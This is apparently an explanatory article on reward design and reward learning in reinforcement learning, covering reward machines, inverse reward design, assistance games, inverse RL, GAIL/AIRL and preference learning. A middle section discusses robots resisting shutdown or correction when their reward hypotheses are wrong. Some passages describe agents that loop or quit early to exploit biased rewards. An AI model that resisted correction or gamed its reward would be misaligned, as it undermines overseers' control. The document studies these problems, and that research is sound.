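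When a user wants to avoid risk, the best action can depend on the past. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses to add 0 or 1. The user scores policies by the average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always adding 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Adding 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. This policy requires the agent to remember the first number, and a reward can express the goal if the state includes that number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which Markov rewards can express several classes of task, including risk-sensitive and multi-objective ones.

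Some researchers prefer to use more than one reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments where agents can shut themselves down or tamper with their own rewards. It argues that no single reward can satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting human correction across these environments. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety before the task.

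*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists 11 ways to state a goal, eight of which can express more than a Markov reward can. But Markov rewards work well with efficient learning and planning algorithms, so designers have a reason to change the state before they give up on Markov rewards.

### Adding memory to the state

Users' goals take different forms, and some need a record of the past.

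| Form of goal | Example | A suitable reward | What the state must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a state | Put the cup on the shelf | 1 on arrival, which ends the episode | Nothing extra |
| Keep a state | Hold a tray level for 100 steps | 1 for each step on which it is level | Nothing extra |
| Avoid something throughout | Deliver the cup without breaking a glass | 1 on delivery if no glass has broken | Whether a glass has broken |
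| Do things in order | Fetch coffee, then go to the office | 1 at the office if the coffee came first | Whether the robot has fetched coffee |
| Meet a deadline | Put the cup on the shelf within 60 steps | 1 on arrival if there is time left | The number of steps left |

An instruction such as "keep the tray level" can describe more than one goal. Rewarding an agent for each time step the tray is level makes one brief tilt a small loss, which suits a user who wants the tray level most of the time. If one tilt would spill the soup on the tray, the user's goal is to avoid tilting it at all.

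A reward machine is a systematic way to add the missing memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a small set of stages with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. In their example, a robot on a grid has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The machine works as follows:

- In the starting stage, picking up coffee moves the machine to the carrying stage, with no reward.
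- In the carrying stage, reaching the office ends the episode with a reward of 1.
- In either stage, stepping on a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0.

Entering the office earns 0 in the starting stage and 1 in the carrying stage, so the reward depends on the past if the state is only the robot's position. Adding the stage to the state makes the reward Markov again, so ordinary algorithms can use it. The same idea solves the cup problem with three stages: no cup placed, red placed and blue placed. The robot earns 1 if the second cup is a different colour from the first.

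The coffee reward is still sparse, but the agent can learn more from each step because it has access to the machine's rules. If it walks into the office without coffee, it can calculate what the same step would have earned with coffee, and learn from both cases. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to generate shaping rewards automatically. A penalty for every step could still teach the agent to break a decoration, because that ends the episode early.

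The designer also needs a reliable way to detect each event, which is easy on a grid but harder with a camera. A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, so it can count visits to a place only up to a fixed limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) cites later designs that extend reward machines, such as counting reward automata and pushdown reward machines.

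More memory lets a reward express more goals, but it doesn't make those goals easy to write down or learn. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that some reward based on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. But this reward often depends on events far apart in time, which makes it extremely hard to use.

### What the user leaves out

These results assume that someone can state the whole goal, but users leave out what they take for granted, such as not breaking the other glasses on the shelf. If the reward function has no term for glasses, the return is the same whether they break or not, so leaving them out has the same effect as saying that they don't matter. Careful designers make mistakes too, and the experts made them even though they had only four numbers to choose for a small grid.

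Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about the goal, not as its definition. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In symbols,

P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × V(written, true))

The left side is the probability that a designer with a given true reward writes a particular reward function. V is the average true return of an agent that pursues the written reward in the training environment. The number β describes the designer's skill. At β = 0 the written reward reveals nothing about the goal, while a designer with a high β nearly always writes one of the best available rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

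P(true | written) ∝ P(true) × exp(β × V(written, true)) / Z(true)

P(true) is how plausible that true reward was beforehand. Z(true) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate true reward doesn't become more probable just because V is high for every option.

Suppose a designer writes "avoid grass" rather than "ignore grass". If the user minds grass, avoiding it gives a true return of 8 and ignoring it gives 5. If the user doesn't mind, avoiding it still gives 8, but ignoring it gives 9 because it takes less time. With β = 1, the designer would write "avoid grass" 95% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the designer's choice raises the probability that the user minds grass to 78%.

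Suppose the robot later encounters lava, which was absent from the training environment. The user's view of lava makes no difference to the true return that each reward the designer could have written would have produced in training. The written reward is therefore no evidence about that view, and the probabilities stay as they were.

The robot then has to decide how to handle this uncertainty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can take four steps across one square of lava or ten steps around it. Crossing the lava might add −50, 0 or 50, all equally likely. The short route averages −4 and the detour gives −10, so a robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The short route now scores −54 and the detour still scores −10, so the robot takes the detour.

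"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test, and measured how often the robot entered lava. A robot that took the written reward literally went through lava when that was shorter. The robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava when it could identify the types of ground. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square. The method still worked well when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

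In these tests, the researchers picked the written rewards themselves, at random in the simpler versions, so the results don't show whether the formula describes the mistakes that real designers make. The method also requires solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards, and it can fail if none of the candidates is close to the true one.

Even when the method works, a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava because it plans for the worst case will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot to need to ask the designer further questions. The designer can also give it more evidence from the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method searches for a true reward that would explain them all.

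### An agent that stays uncertain

Assistance games make learning about the goal part of the task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates them as it watches the person. The robot needs no separate reward for asking questions, because a useful answer raises the shared reward. For example, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what a button does.

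The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips. Making two paperclips earns 1.04, but a robot that assumes the person is simply working efficiently learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it estimates θ as 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, they are worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, which earns 1, the robot infers an even preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.04 on the person's own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

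Uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to accept being switched off. If it thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average. If it lets a well-informed person veto the plan, the average rises to 6, because the person will stop the plan only when it is bad. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that the robot takes a shutdown order as evidence that being off is better.

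Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this depends on the robot's list of possible rewards being right. If a programming error removed every reward under which the plan is bad, the robot would be certain the plan was good and would gain nothing from letting a person stop it. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, such as one small verified component working correctly.

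A robot can also resist correction when the true goal is on its list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At a certain point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other shape allows the next block to go at the side or on top. If the robot gives the right shape a probability b and expects the person to build efficiently, seeing a block at the side raises that probability to

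b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

If b starts at 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would not help either, because that points to the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person can't correct it in time.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that expects the person to choose informative actions. A person who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, so when the block is at the side, the robot can identify the shape the person wants. They prove that a fast calculation finds the best strategy for both players in a class of games where one action can reveal the goal. Earlier critics worried that such a robot would misread people who weren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still responds more readily to what people do, though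 their proof covers only this class of games.

Larger games are much harder to solve because the agent has to plan while considering a huge number of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the house plan, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The reward was +1 for each correct change to the blocks and −1 for each wrong one.

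The standard algorithm PPO learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it scored better by doing nothing, much as a robot that rarely succeeded scored better by quitting. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building. Their own algorithm learns to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search for good moves. In tests with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

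Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. It learned from their corrections. For example, after a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed several others. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

These results show that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. They don't resolve Carey's objection, though, because the training and test houses came from the same collection and the assistant's assumptions about likely goals were roughly right. The assistant also depended on a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models based purely on maximising reward predicted people's actions poorly, so they combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions.

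## How is a reward learned from demonstrations?

People who can't write a reward function for a task can often still perform it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which involves weighing speed against following distance, lane position and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted they could specify the right weights.

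A demonstration is a recording of a person or another system doing the task. Some algorithms copy the demonstrated actions. Others, called inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, infer a reward function that would explain the actions and then train an agent on it.

### Copying the actions

Copying, or behaviour cloning, trains a neural network to predict the action a person chose in each state of a demonstration. This requires no reward and no trial and error. But once the robot starts to act, its own actions determine which states it sees next. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that small errors lead the robot into states that the demonstrations rarely covered, where it makes more errors.

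Suppose a policy copied from demonstrations makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never gets back on course afterwards. On average, it spends about half a step off course in a 10-step task and about 37 steps off course in a 100-step task, so a task ten times as long leads to about 70 times as many steps off course. If each mistake affected only its own step, the 100-step average would be 1.

The DAgger algorithm reduces this problem. The robot runs its own policy, an expert labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken, and the robot retrains on the old and new data together. After several rounds, the data cover the situations the robot gets into. Other methods call on the expert only when the policy's uncertainty is high. Both approaches need the expert to be available during training.

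Copied actions also transfer poorly to new surroundings. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help it at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that infers a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen. An inferred reward can also suit a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's, since the best movements for one may not be the best for the other.

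### Rewards that explain a choice

Suppose a person carries cups from the kitchen to a garden table. Two paths of equal length lead there, one dry and one muddy, and the person always takes the dry one.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. When rewards depend only on the state, the policy's action in each state must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. In the garden, this means only that the dry path earns at least as much as the muddy one. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy the condition, and so do 100 and −5. Zero for both paths also satisfies it, because any behaviour is optimal when every reward is zero.

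Ng and Russell suggested choosing whichever of these rewards most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Linear programming can find it efficiently. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this method assigns 1 to the dry path and −1 to the muddy one. But the gap of 2 comes from the limits the designer set, so the method would infer the same reward function for someone who hates mud and someone who slightly prefers clean shoes.

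### Matching what the demonstrator does

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as a demonstrator without identifying the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as "in the right lane" or "touching another car". The designer supplies the features, and only the weights are unknown. A policy's expected return is then

return = w · μ

where w is the list of weights and μ lists how often each feature occurs on average, with later occurrences discounted. If two policies have the same μ, they have the same return whatever the weights are. So the agent only has to match the demonstrator's feature counts. The algorithm works as follows:

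1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, within a fixed size limit, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy on the reward with those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Now suppose the person takes the dry path on 80% of trips and the muddy one on 20%. If the algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the muddy path, step 2 gives the dry path a positive weight and the muddy path an equal negative one. Training on that reward produces a policy that always takes the dry path. The algorithm then stops, because no weights can give the person's behavior a higher reward than both policies. Using the dry policy for 80% of trips and the muddy one for the rest matches the person's feature counts exactly, but the final weights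 give both paths the same reward and so don't reflect the person's preference for the dry one.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm always stops and that the resulting mixture performs nearly as well as the demonstrator on the true reward. But with 15 features, their formula requires about 19,000 demonstrations to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the mixture falls short of the demonstrator by no more than a tenth of the largest possible return.

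In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. An experiment on a simulated grid compared feature matching with a method that copied the demonstrator's action in any square seen in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. Feature matching came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, while the copying method needed many more. The test suited feature matching, though, because the algorithm had a model of how the grid worked and its features included the regions that determined the true reward.

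Another experiment used a driving simulator with 15 features and gave the algorithm one two-minute recording of each of five driving styles. The algorithm reproduced all five, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The polite driver and the policy learned from it both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The learned weights mostly made sense, with a negative weight on collisions for the polite driver and a positive one for the aggressive driver. But a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars also got a slightly positive weight on collisions, even though that driver hit cars only because they were in the way.

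### Using the frequency of choices

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the 20% of muddy trips as information about how strongly the person prefers the dry path. Many distributions over paths would match the demonstrator's feature counts. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

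P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the available paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and higher rewards make a path exponentially more likely. In the garden,

P(dry) / P(muddy) = exp(r_dry − r_muddy) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

so the rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Their absolute levels remain unknown. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as 11.39 and 10.

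In larger problems, the algorithm finds the weights by repeated small adjustments. The gradient, which gives the direction of each adjustment, is

gradient = observed feature counts − feature counts the model expects

If the person uses the dry path more often than the model predicts, the reward for that path goes up. In the table, both rewards start at zero, and each update adds the full gradient.

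| Updates | Reward for dry path | Reward for muddy path | Expected share of dry trips | Gradient for dry path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 65% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 71% | 0.09 |
| After many | 0.69 | −0.69 | 80% | 0 |

If the algorithm started from 10 and 10, it would end at 10.69 and 9.31, so the final levels depend on the starting point. The gap also depends on how careful we assume the person is. If the true formula were exp(2 × reward), which describes someone who makes fewer slips, the same 80% would imply a gap of only 0.69.

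Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Method | Average share of route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
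|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Best version of a model that scores single turns | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy improves on the next-best model by only about one or two percentage points, but the difference is statistically significant. The model that scores single turns has a built-in bias. If three routes are equally good and two of them share the first turn, it gives the separate route a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, whereas maximum entropy gives each a third. The test shows that the fitted reward predicts routes well, but it is weaker evidence that the reward captures what the drivers cared about.

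The formula above needs a correction when actions have random results, and the 2008 paper used an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles randomness by modelling each action as a choice made before its result is known. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

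### What demonstrations leave open

More demonstrations would help estimate the 80% more precisely but would never reveal the level of the rewards. Adding 10 to the reward for each path has the same effect as giving the kitchen a potential of −10 and the garden table a potential of 0. Potential-based hints don't change the best behaviour, so watching that behaviour can't reveal whether the person's reward includes them.

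*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what we could learn about a reward from unlimited amounts of several kinds of data. In the table, "noisy" means that people make mistakes according to a known exponential formula like the one above.

| Data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
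| Noisy demonstrations | Potential-based hints, and how reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential-based hints that give every starting state the same potential |
| Noisy comparisons of episodes and parts of episodes | Only the rewards for steps that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons of episodes and parts of episodes | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

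Both kinds of demonstration, and comparisons of whole episodes, also leave open the rewards for steps the agent can never reach.

A demonstrator's mistakes make the data more informative if the model of those mistakes is correct. A reward of zero for both paths is consistent with a perfect demonstrator who always stays dry. Under the noisy model, the same reward would produce a 50/50 split, so the observed 80% rules it out.

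Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that most of these data sources determine the reward well enough to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception. They might rank a cup on the shelf above one on the table, and both above a broken cup. But whether the robot should risk a throw that breaks the cup half the time depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which a ranking doesn't show.

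The ambiguity matters more when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose a robot releases a cup and it lands upright half the time. A reward of 10 for upright and −10 for fallen averages 0 per release. So does a reward of 0 for both, or −10 for upright and 10 for fallen. Demonstrations can't distinguish between these three rewards. If a better gripper raises the share of upright landings to 90%, the averages become 8, 0 and −8.

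Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the new environment changes how likely an action's results are. The learned reward for that action can then be wrong by any amount and still fit the data. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the action's result as well as on the state and the action, so a designer can avoid this particular problem by using a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Demonstrations from several environments can also narrow the range of rewards that fit the data.

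### When the demonstrator is misread

These results assume that the algorithm uses the right model of how people choose. Suppose the gate to the muddy path was locked on 80% of days, and the person took that path whenever it was open. The records would still show 80% dry trips and 20% muddy ones. An algorithm that didn't account for the gate would infer that the person preferred the dry path, when they actually preferred the muddy one.

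Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model will ever fully describe how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. For example, most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are false. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward, though better models reduced the errors. They also cite work showing that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

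Skalse and Abate cite a proof that an algorithm can settle on a degenerate explanation when it learns the person's habits and reward together from a single stream of data and favours the simplest joint explanation. In the garden, the data fit a person who prefers muddy paths and usually gets it wrong as well as they fit one who prefers dry paths and usually gets what they want.

A reward that misstates the person's motives can still work well for an agent that only has to imitate, but an agent trained to maximise that reward will act on the error. With the fitted gap of 1.39, such an agent takes the dry path every time. This improves on the person's behaviour if the muddy trips were mistakes, but if the person took the muddy path on days when a child was asleep beside the dry one, the agent will wake the child.

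### Learning from a discriminator

The methods so far need hand-picked features, and many of them solve a full planning or reinforcement learning problem each time the weights change. Adversarial methods replace the features with a neural network and update the reward and the policy in turn. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). It repeats a short loop:

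1. The agent runs its current policy and records its states and actions.
2. A classifier called the discriminator trains to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. Its output D is close to 1 for steps that look like the demonstrator's and close to 0 for steps that look like the agent's.
3. The agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher D, for example −ln(1 − D).
4. The agent updates its policy on that reward, and the loop starts again.

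With enough data, the best discriminator gives each option a score of

D = demonstrator's frequency / (demonstrator's frequency + agent's frequency)

The table applies this to the two paths.

| Agent's share of dry trips | D for dry path | D for muddy path | Reward for dry path | Reward for muddy path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

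The reward favours whichever path the agent takes less often than the demonstrator does. Once the agent matches the demonstrator, both paths earn the same, so a new robot trained on the final discriminator would earn nothing extra by staying out of the mud. GAIL produces a policy, but its reward isn't designed for reuse. This form of the reward is also never negative, which can affect whether an agent learns to end an episode.

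Fu, Luo and Levine designed AIRL to produce a reward that can be reused, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The loop is the same, but the discriminator has a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

Here π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action, and f is a learned function. When the agent matches the demonstrator, D is again 0.5 everywhere, which requires exp(f) to equal π. In the garden, f is then ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the dry path and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the muddy one. The difference is ln 4, the same as the maximum entropy answer, so f still reflects the preference for the dry path when training ends.

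On its own, f mixes the immediate reward with the value of what comes later, which can mislead an agent in a new environment. AIRL therefore splits it into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of a potential-based hint, so they can absorb that part of the ambiguity and leave the reward in g. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. They disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot and trained it on a reward learned this way, and it learned a new way to move forward. Rewards that could also depend on the action transferred poorly.

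### Judging instead of demonstrating

Some users can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. They may be unable to steer a robot arm with many joints, for example, or do a backflip. They can instead compare pairs of recordings and say which is better. The usual model of their answers, as Skalse and colleagues describe it, is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βG_A) / (exp(βG_A) + exp(βG_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_A − G_B)))

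where G_A and G_B are the returns of the two recordings and β describes how reliably the person picks the better one. This is the logistic formula, and an algorithm fits the reward function by making the person's actual answers as probable as possible. If β is 1 and people prefer the recording of the dry trip 80% of the time, the two returns again differ by ln 4. If they prefer it 99% of the time, the difference is ln 99, or about 4.6.

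Christiano and colleagues used this approach in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. The agent practised between comparisons, so people judged new behaviour as it appeared.

If people compare recordings of different lengths, their choices can also determine the overall level of the reward, which demonstrations leave open. Asking whether a muddy trip is better than no trip shows whether the trip should earn more or less than zero. When two recordings are the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally, so the choice between them doesn't reveal the constant. Fitting a reward to people's choices also risks treating a means as an end.

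### Five demonstrations on a real robot

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pixels* that inverse reinforcement learning often needs hand-picked features or many demonstrations, while learning from comparisons usually needs repeated human feedback. Their method, FLORA, learns a reward from five demonstrations. It assumes that a successful demonstration makes steady progress and looks for a formula that measures that progress, rather than for a reward that would make the demonstrator's choices optimal.

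FLORA reduces each video to the movements of points on the gripper, the object and the target, so that colours and backgrounds matter less. A language model then writes short programs that turn these movements into a progress score, and a numerical search tunes the thresholds and weights in each program. FLORA compares the programs by how well their scores rise over time and match the stages of the task, and the language model uses the results to write improved versions. The best program's score serves as a potential. The robot receives changes in this potential as an extra reward, added to a reward for success from a separate classifier.

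FLORA also records the highest milestone the robot has reached and uses it as a second potential, so dropping an object late in the task doesn't cancel all the hints for earlier progress. Like other potentials, both must count as zero when an episode ends.

Xu and colleagues used a robot arm to compare FLORA with the success signal alone and with ReWiND, a reward model trained on a large collection of robot recordings plus the same five demonstrations. The table shows the number of successes in 20 attempts.

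| Task | Training time | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a box | 60 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

On the two easier tasks, FLORA's main benefit was saving time, since ReWiND reached 20 out of 20 on both within 40 minutes. Besides the five recordings, people provided separate demonstrations to give the policies a starting point, with five for the easier tasks and 20 for the bulb task.

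The same reward also worked for variations of the box task without refitting. After 30 minutes of new training, the robot opened two unfamiliar boxes in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts, and succeeded in 15 when the camera had moved by nearly 45 degrees. With ReWiND, it succeeded in 0, 0 and 2 attempts on the same three variations.

In simulation, Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same movements. The network tracked progress in successful attempts slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 against the program's 0.97. But it was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random attempts, scoring 0.60 against the program's 0.80, because it was trained only on successes and had little basis for recognising failure.

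The choice of demonstrations also mattered. On one simulated task, FLORA still worked when three of the five demonstrations were clumsy, but when all five were, its ranking score for objects in new positions fell from 0.92 to 0.13. The score fell to 0.17 when the five demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible positions.

The assumption of steady progress also causes problems when the robot has to backtrack. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partly out before trying again, and FLORA penalises that movement. The robot regains the lost reward when it reinserts the peg, but the penalty can still discourage it from learning to pull back. Similarly, if every demonstration attaches a table's four legs in the same order, the learned score discourages other orders that would work just as well.

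## Do learned rewards also make agents quit or linger?

Learned rewards can also make agents quit or linger, often because of the formula for the reward rather than the demonstrations. An agent that learns from a discriminator gets a reward at every step and nothing after the episode ends. It therefore gains by prolonging the episode if every reward is positive and by ending it early if every reward is negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can happen even when the discriminator has learned nothing.

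### Turning a discriminator's output into a reward

The discriminator's output D is higher for steps that look more like the demonstrator's. Researchers commonly turn D into a reward in one of three ways.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | After the end | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive: −ln(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0 | Long episodes |
| Always negative: ln D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | 0 | Short episodes |
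| Mixed: ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | Short episodes early in training |

All three rewards rise with D. Designers rarely choose deliberately to make the reward zero after an episode ends; it is zero because they add up rewards only until the last step.

The mixed reward can be positive or negative. An untrained agent is easy to tell apart from the demonstrator, so D is low for most of the agent's steps and most of its rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents at this stage often learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the demonstrator.

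The theory behind these rewards doesn't predict the problem because it assumes that all episodes have the same length. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) points out that maximising the rewards makes the agent's behaviour match the demonstrator's only under this assumption.

### A loop that beats the demonstration

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the always-positive reward with three states. The agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2. From there it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to state 1. The demonstrator goes from 1 to 2 to the goal. Suppose the agent goes back once before finishing, so its path is 1, 2, 1, 2, goal.

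The best discriminator compares how often the expert and the agent take each step. The table uses base-10 logarithms, as the paper's example does. Natural logarithms would multiply every reward by about 2.3 without changing which path is better.

| Step | Share of demonstrator's steps | Share of agent's steps | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
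| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.477 |

With γ = 0.99, the returns are

Direct: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77

One loop: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

The discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as one the demonstrator never takes. But the lowest possible reward is zero, so the agent loses nothing by going back and can then collect another 0.301.

Let a be the reward for moving from 1 to 2, and b the reward for reaching the goal. The direct path is better only if

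a + γ²a + γ³b < a + γb

which simplifies to

a < b(1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99, the inequality holds only if a is less than about 2% of b, but a is 63% of b. With these rewards, γ would have to be below about 0.73, which would make the agent too short-sighted for most tasks.

Looping forever is better still, with a return of 0.301/(1 − 0.99²), or about 15.1. The reward for reaching the goal rises as the agent reaches it less often, but it would have to rise from 0.477 to about 15 to make finishing the better choice, which requires D to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

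Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, extend the argument to demonstrations of any length. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other. An agent can copy every step but the last, then keep alternating between a wrong action and a right one. This earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62.

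### When bias looks like imitation

The same bias helps on tasks where the agent should keep going. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every step, which turned the always-positive reward into a constant survival bonus of 0.69. Without demonstrations, the robot scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions.

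A constant penalty can work just as well when an episode can end only in success. Jena and colleagues gave an agent −0.69 at every step on a small grid where episodes ended only at the goal. The agent reached the goal in every test episode, without demonstrations.

A reward biased in the wrong direction can make good demonstrations useless. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded demonstrations with a virtual reality headset and hand controller. With the always-positive reward, the arm failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. It learned quickly from human demonstrations once the program also learned a reward for ended episodes.

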